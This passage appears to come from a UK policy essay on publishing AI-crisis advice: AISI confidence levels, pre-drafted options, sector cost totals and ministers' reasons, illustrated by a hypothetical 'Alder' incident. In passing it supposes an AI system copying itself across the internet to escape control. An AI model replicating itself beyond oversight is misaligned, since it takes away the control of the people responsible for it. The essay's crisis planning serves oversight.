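Publication cannot depend on ministers' goodwill. In its 2026 response to the Covid Inquiry, the government kept the decision to publish for itself. A fixed deadline of a few days, which ministers could extend only by giving a reason to someone outside the Cabinet Office, would make it harder for them to cite security when they want to avoid embarrassment.

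Attaching confidence levels to advice would carry over easily to AI, and it would have the most effect on a minister who wanted to say that AISI had "not confirmed" a link. But an attacker who learns that AISI is only 60% sure may conclude that the attack has fooled it. AISI could reduce this risk by giving ministers the number and publishing only "moderate confidence". Where there is no settled method for measuring a risk, a confidence level can make a guess look like a measurement. AISI should therefore also tell ministers what evidence would change its assessment, such as the developer's records in the Alder case.

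Publishing a list of options instead of one recommendation would warn an attacker what the government might do next, and writing the list takes time. Ministers facing an AI system that was copying itself across the internet might need an instruction within minutes. Officials can address both problems by preparing the options in advance and keeping them private until the emergency is over. Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that governments can draft international crisis plans while the pressure is low and leave the most contentious questions, such as enforcement, until later.

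In the Alder case, a paper whose only options were withdrawal or doing nothing would have left out the best compromise, which was to make staff approve each action.

**Published economic advice.** To estimate the cost of withdrawing Alder, officials would have to find out which hospitals, banks and power companies relied on it. Attackers could use that information to choose targets, but officials could publish totals for each sector and keep the names secret. The bigger problem is that nobody can work out these costs quickly. During the pandemic the Treasury warned of economic catastrophe without costing the alternative. Unless officials have recorded in advance which essential services use which models, ministers will again have careful technical advice but little more than a guess about the economy.

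A minister's full written reasons for an order might reveal secret intelligence, or which supplier the government suspected. Ministers could give that part to Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which examines the secret services in private, and publish the rest. The published part should include the value judgement, since knowing how a government weighs appointments against lost business would hardly help an attacker. On Monday evening the minister could have written: "AISI thinks Alder is probably at fault. I am keeping it running with human checks, because withdrawing it would save few extra appointments at a very high cost to firms. That is my decision, and I will review it on Wednesday."
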